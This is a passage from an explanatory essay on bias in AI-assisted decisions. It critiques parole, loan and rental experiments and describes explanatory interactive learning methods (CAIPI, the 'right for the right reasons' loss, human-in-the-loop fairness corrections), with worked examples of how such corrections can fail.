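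However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart. The researchers averaged the size of each person's gap, ignoring its direction, so that one person's bias against Black candidates would not cancel another's against white candidates. Chance differences don't cancel either, and they tend to be larger when there are fewer decisions. Someone who tosses a fair coin for four Black and four white candidates will often deny parole to three of one group and one of the other, a gap of 50 points. With 16 candidates in each group, a gap that large is rare.

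| | Alone (8 decisions) | With recommendation (16) | With recommendation and bias chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average racial gap in denials | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Average gap from tossing a fair coin | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

A person with no racial bias would have produced almost the same figures. Participants who denied parole to fewer than half of the candidates would have somewhat smaller gaps by chance, but these gaps would shrink in the same way from one condition to the next. The researchers say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the rising number of decisions had no significant effect. This is hard to reconcile with the coin-toss calculation. The researchers could settle the matter by comparing equal numbers of decisions from each condition.

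Another reported benefit has a similar weakness. The share of denials that went to people who reoffended rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% with the chart, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so 60% accuracy implies that at least 55% of the denials participants made alone were correct. The 45% must come from averaging each participant's share, which can vary widely when someone has denied parole only once or twice.

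Even without these problems, the study would provide little evidence about correcting a biased model, because its AI was not biased. The recommendations were balanced across race, sex and reoffending, and a random number generator produced the bias shown on the charts. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (57%) as without it (59%), and they found the system harder to use with the chart.

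### Persuasion or correction

The rental and loan experiments seem to contradict the parole study, but the difference may come from what people were shown. A chart of the reasons for a refusal can make the refusal persuasive, while people shown a measured disparity learn which way the model is biased and by how much. As discussed earlier, the psychologists Wilson and Brekke held that people need to know both the direction and the size of a bias to correct it.

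But the studies differ in much more than the type of explanation. A person's group predicted the outcome in the rental and loan tasks but not in the parole task, so following a biased model could look sensible in the first two. Few of the travel agents were Black, compared with half of the parole participants. The first two studies, unlike the parole study, also kept the direction of each person's gap, so chance errors tended to cancel out on average. The drop in the parole study's gaps was so close to what chance predicts that the studies may not contradict each other.

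The loan experiment is the better test because the task and the models stayed the same while the information changed. It supports the first half of the reading fairly well. Explanations moved decisions towards the model, much as predictions with reasons anchored people labelling incomes. Participants' comments about "good" and bad colleges also matched the bars on the chart.

The second half has weaker support. Disclosing the rates raised the ratio significantly only for people who had explanations and saw universities. For people who saw gender, the estimated rise was 0.09 with or without explanations, and it wasn't significant in either case. The groups without explanations were also smaller, at 45 to 51 people compared with 68 or 69, so the experiment could more easily have missed an effect in them. There was also no control group that judged a second set of profiles without a disclosure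 in between, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from the hint given by the survey question about fairness across genders.

People can act on a disparity when they have a reason to. In Yang and colleagues' study, participants who saw only their own acceptance rates for two groups became fairer, but they had instructions to equalise the rates and could earn a bonus for doing so. The loan participants had no such instructions or bonus. They also judged applicants one at a time, which Goyal and colleagues note makes it hard to decide which women most deserve a different answer. A figure such as "60% of men and 40% of women" does not identify those women. A bar for Bryn Mawr in the chart comes closer to identifying them, provided the reader knows it is a women's college. That may be why disclosure worked best in combination with the chart.

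A cleaner experiment would give people a model with a real bias and randomly assign them to see its predictions alone, with reasons, with the measured disparity, or with both. Everyone would make the same number of decisions. The researchers would count answers to "neutral" cases separately and take the correct answers from records the bias had not affected.

### What an audit and a dataset would keep

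An explanation can show no sign of bias even when the model is biased, so auditors also need to compare the model's outcomes across groups. For the loan model that used universities, this simply means comparing the acceptance rates of women (40%) and men (60%). But an auditor can do this only if someone has recorded the applicants' genders, which were not among the model's inputs.

The decisions in these studies were made only for the experiments. They would become labels only if a lender, a letting site or a parole board recorded them and trained a model on them. If a lender did so with explanations on the screen, a fall of seven points would add 70 refusals to its records for every 1,000 women who applied. Whether the next model refused more women would depend on how those refusals were distributed. If they were concentrated on a few colleges, as the chart made more likely, refusals could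 become the majority of labels there, as in the North district, and the next model would refuse every similar applicant.

The source of each decision would therefore be worth recording too. The model had no significant effect on the travel agents' bids after it was removed, so a developer who wanted to train on bids would do better to use those people made without it.

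## A face classifier: correcting a model through its explanations

A loan officer who notices that a model penalizes applicants for attending a women's college can overrule it in each case, but the penalty stays in the model. In explanatory interactive learning, people correct the model's reasons as well as its answers. The officer could mark the college as something the model should not have used, and training would then discourage the model from using it. Most experiments with this method use images, where a reason is a patch of pixels that a person can point to.

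### Right for the wrong reasons

The method builds on explainable active learning, in which people see a model's predicted label and the reasons for it. In the version that Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, people respond to both. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction and the reasons are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the person marks the irrelevant part of the input, such as the kitchen in a photograph that the model correctly labeled "woman" because there was a kitchen behind her.

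Teso and Kersting's procedure, called CAIPI, turns that mark into new training examples. It copies the photograph, alters the marked part at random in each copy, and keeps the label. When the training examples show the same woman in front of several random backgrounds, always labelled "woman", the background is of little use for predicting the label.

They tested the procedure on small pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the patch's shade matched the type of garment, while in the test pictures it was random. A neural network trained without corrections classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%. All the corrections were made by a program that had the exact location of each patch.

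The highlighting can also help people notice a fault. In a questionnaire, 17 students watched a model make the same five predictions with and without highlighted pixels. Without the highlighting, 11 believed the model had learned to classify pictures correctly. Only five believed this when they saw that the highlighted pixels never matched the true rule.

### One photograph, two penalties

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had earlier built the correction into the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For one photograph, leaving out a standard term that keeps the model's weights small, the loss is

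L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ)²

The first part penalises wrong answers. In it, pₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k, and yₖ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The second part penalises the model for relying on pixels that someone has marked as irrelevant. A_d is 1 if pixel x_d has been marked and 0 otherwise, and the derivative measures how much the model's output would shift if that pixel changed slightly. The number λ sets the weight of the second part relative to the first.

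Suppose the photograph of the woman in the kitchen consists of two numbers, x₁ for the woman and x₂ for the kitchen, both equal to 1. A model gives "woman" a probability of σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. One model puts a weight of 2 on the kitchen and 0 on the woman, and another does the reverse. Suppose also that someone marks the kitchen as irrelevant and that λ is 0.05.

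| Model relies on | Probability of "woman" | Penalty for the answer | Penalty for the reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kitchen | 88% | 0.127 | 0.116 | 0.243 |
| The woman | 88% | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |

Training on the label alone would not favor either model. The mark on the kitchen makes the first model's loss almost twice as high, so training moves towards the second.

Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ so that the two parts are of similar size, as they are here for the first model. If λ is far too large, the labels have too little effect on training, and the model does no better than guessing. A developer cannot safely choose λ by checking accuracy on spare photographs from the same source, because those photographs show the same kitchens.

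The researchers' network, trained on handwritten digits with a grey patch that revealed the digit, scored 55% on test pictures with random patches, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. Penalising the network for relying on the patch restored its score to 96%.

Another of their experiments used small pictures made of coloured squares, which could be sorted equally well by a rule about the corners or a rule about the top row. Without correction, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule, and marking 50 pictures (0.2% of the data) was enough if every training batch included some of them. Teso and Kersting used the same pictures and could push a suitable model towards either rule. The labels were identical in both cases, so the corrector's opinion about what was relevant decided which rule the model learned,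 which means a corrector can introduce a prejudice as well as remove one.

### Men, women and backgrounds

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, February 2026) applies both methods to a model that labels people in photographs "male" or "female". The researchers took 915 photographs for each label from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Each photograph showed one person in the foreground, with clothes and surroundings as well as a face. The first author labelled the photographs by eye, and the researchers left out people whose gender was unclear.

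A program, not a human trainer, corrected the model's reasons. It used COCO's outlines of the people in each photograph and marked everything outside them as irrelevant. The study therefore shows how precise, consistent corrections affect the model, but not what people would mark or whether their prejudices would influence those marks.

The researchers compared six image networks and reported detailed results for one, EfficientNet-B0. In each round, the program corrected five photographs, chosen either because the network was unsure about them or because it was right and more than 90% confident. They tried CAIPI with one, three or five altered copies, the penalty on wrong reasons, and both methods together, for 22 settings in all. They measured the network's focus by how much of the highlighting in its explanations fell on the background, and its fairness by the shares of its errors that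 involved men and women.

| Correction | Highlighting on background | Accuracy | Errors involving men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74.6% | 46.2% and 53.8% |
| CAIPI, one copy, unsure | 70% | 75.4% | 47.2% and 52.8% |
| CAIPI, five copies, unsure | 82% | 71.2% | 51.3% and 48.7% |
| CAIPI, five copies, confident | 58% | 66.1% | 48.0% and 52.0% |
| Penalty, confident | 67% | 71.1% | 47.4% and 52.6% |
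| Both, one copy, confident | 51% | 73.3% | 47.1% and 52.9% |

The corrections usually changed which parts of the image the network relied on. The background's share of the highlighting fell in 19 of the 22 settings. In the settings with the penalty, however, training had directly targeted the explanations that the researchers then measured.

The evidence on fairness is much weaker. Satriani and colleagues single out the 48–52 split as a more balanced result, but that network misclassified more women and more men. If the test set contained equal numbers of each, the uncorrected network misclassified about 27% of women and 23% of men, and the corrected one about 35% and 33%. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell more for men than for women.

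Three of the four settings with the most even splits had more of their highlighting on the background than the uncorrected network did, so a more even split didn't depend on ignoring the background either.

All these differences come from very few photographs. The paper describes a test set of 257, but the accuracies for the uncorrected network and for CAIPI fit a test set of 118. The stated training, validation and test sets also leave exactly 118 photographs unaccounted for. If the test set was 118, CAIPI's gain in accuracy, from 74.58% to 75.42%, came from classifying one more photograph correctly. With either test set, the uncorrected network misclassified only two to five more women than men, so chance could easily account for both the original imbalance and the improvement.

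### When people supply the reasons

Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, let members of the public correct a model's reasons and then retrained it. In their second study, 66 people reviewed a loan model's decisions on 100 applications. They could mark a decision as unfair, which reversed the label, and change how much attributes such as income or age counted. After each correction, the program retrained that person's copy of the model and showed the new acceptance rates for different groups. People could undo a correction if they disliked the effect.

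The researchers then combined everyone's corrections in one model. The table gives the lowest acceptance rate of any group divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates.

| Groups compared | Original model | Corrected labels | Corrected labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital statuses | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age groups | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The corrections affected the retrained model but did not reliably make it more equal. The corrected labels brought acceptance rates closer together across marital statuses but moved them further apart between men and women and between age groups. When the weights were corrected too, all three ratios of acceptance rates between groups fell below their original values. Taka and colleagues describe the result for men and women as still fair because the ratio stays above 0.8, but it does not stay above 0.8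 once the weights are also corrected.

Prejudice may be the cause, or participants may have meant something else by fairness. Beforehand, 31 of the 66 had said that people should receive the same treatment whether or not the law protects them, a standard that does not require equal acceptance rates. Participants also raised the weight on owning property by 120% on average. Someone might do that without thinking about age, simply because homeowners seem safer borrowers, and could still harm any age group that seldom owns a home. The combined data were also messy, because everyone saw the applications in the same order and many people gave conflicting verdicts on the same ones.

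An earlier study by the same team, with 58 people who could not see the effects of their corrections, had slightly better results. Their combined corrections raised the ratio for men and women from 0.76 to 0.77, although about a quarter of participants made it worse in their own copies of the model. Twenty-eight people changed the weight on gender, reducing it by 73% on average. Yet the combined model's ratio was 0.77 with or without the new weights, which is consistent with other attributes carrying much the same information as gender.

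People can also agree on an answer and disagree about the reasons. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, had 744 crowd workers label short texts and mark the words that justified their labels. The workers came from six groups defined by age and ethnicity. Even when all six groups gave a text the same label, they marked different words. On reviews, the words young Black workers marked overlapped least with those marked by the others. Only one worker from each group marked each text, so the study can't show whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. Still, a developer who collects reasons from one kind of person may teach the model that person's way of reading, and a test that checks only labels would not reveal it.

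### Early mistakes and late mistakes

The program sets the order in which people see a model's explanations, and that order can affect their judgment. In an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw a system succeed relied on it too much, while people who first saw it fail underestimated it. If this also happened during corrections, two equally fair-minded people who saw the explanations in different orders could teach a model different reasons.

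*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The model was fictitious, so the researchers could control its mistakes.

In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 photographs, and the box was correct on 60% of them. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs and believed the researchers had updated the model in between. In the first session, the boxes were correct 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The second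 session was the same for everyone.

Order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections. On average, participants' boxes covered 75–76% of the face in all three groups of the first experiment, and 78% in all three groups in the second session of the other experiment. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were also nearly the same across groups.

The only clear effect appeared on difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong. Among people who had seen most of the mistakes early, final boxes overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in each of the other two groups. This five-point difference is small, as Pesenti and colleagues say, but by their figures it is about half a standard deviation. A developer could deal with it by shuffling the items. In the second experiment, the first session did not significantly affect how much people agreed with the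 model afterwards.

The position of the model's box seems to have mattered more than the order. In the first experiment, participants covered 80% of the face when the box started in the right place and 69% when it started in the wrong place. This gap is larger than any difference due to order, though the time needed to move a box may explain part of it, and the photographs also differed.

These results are reassuring about corrections that have a right answer. Honeycutt and colleagues describe fixing such boxes as correcting objective errors, with no room for nuance. Deciding whether a lender should count home ownership, by contrast, requires judgment. The participants in these experiments also had no prejudice to act on.

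### Editing a sentence

Some reasons are easier to correct in words. In July 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues published a method that lets people edit statements about what a preference model has inferred from their choices. A language model condenses the possible reasons for a choice into ten, such as a film's emotional depth, each on a scale from low to high. The preference model then learns ten weights, one for each reason, instead of thousands that nobody could interpret.

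Like the loss for photographs, the calculation has a part for answers and a part for reasons. Write θ for the list of weights and θ̄ for the weights implied by the person's edits. Apart from a standard term that keeps the weights small, the program minimises

(error in predicting the person's choices) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where μ sets how strongly the edits pull on the weights.

The experiments on moral dilemmas and films had about 450 participants apiece, who each made 20 choices. Before any edits, restricting the model to the ten reasons rather than to ten random directions improved its predictions of a person's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Confirming or removing statements then helped only with dilemmas. A separate group could instead change the strength of each statement on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".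 Their edits added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The edits were most useful when the model had seen only a few choices.

So edits can improve the model, but only in the sense that it better predicts what the same person will choose. Suppose the college's labeller reads "prefers applicants from outside the North district", feels embarrassed and removes it, but keeps rejecting applicants from the North district. The edited model would predict the labeller's decisions less well, so the edit would fail this test, although the college might prefer the edited model. If the language model had left the district off its list, the labeller would have had no sentence to remove. Wojtowicz and colleagues also warn that the list may inherit the language model's biases.

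### What a correction leaves behind

Marking a region as irrelevant, like deleting a column from a dataset, can fail because the remaining data may still support the same bias. The outlines in Satriani and colleagues' study include clothing, so their network could satisfy every correction and still classify someone as a woman because of a skirt. Hiding the person would not remove the clues to gender either. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reports that when researchers hid people's appearance in COCO photographs, the backgrounds still differed by gender. In the hardest of three such tests, a model scored 58.3 on a scale where guessing would score 50.

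The table shows both kinds of correction applied to the college's 500 qualified applicants. As before, the labeller accepted 425 of them and rejected the 75 who live in the North district. The files show only whether an applicant lives there. The retrained model gives the yes/no answer that minimises its errors on the labels.

| Correction | Retrained model |
|---|---|
| None | Rejects the 75 in North |
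| Penalise use of the district | Accepts all 500 |
| Penalise use of the district, but applicants' schools identify the same 75 | Rejects the 75 in North |
| Copy 76 accepted applicants, move the copies into North, keep "accept" | Accepts all 500 |
| Copy each rejected applicant six times, move the copies out of North, keep "reject" | Rejects all 500 |

The last row shows a danger specific to CAIPI, which keeps the label when someone corrects the reason. A corrector who agrees with the rejections but is embarrassed that they were based on address would add 450 examples of well-qualified applicants from other districts labelled "reject". These outnumber the 425 acceptances, so the model learns to reject everybody. The method assumes that the answer was right and only the reason was wrong, but a prejudiced label is itself a wrong answer.

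Ross and colleagues suggest a way to find substitutes such as the applicants' schools. A developer trains a model, trains another with a penalty for using whatever the first relied on most, and repeats this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then compare several accurate models that rely on different features. At the college, however, the developer would measure accuracy against the labeller's decisions. The models that reject the 75 applicants because of their district or their school would score 100%. The first model to accept all 500 qualified applicants would score 85%, and the developer might take that drop as the signal to stop and discard that model.
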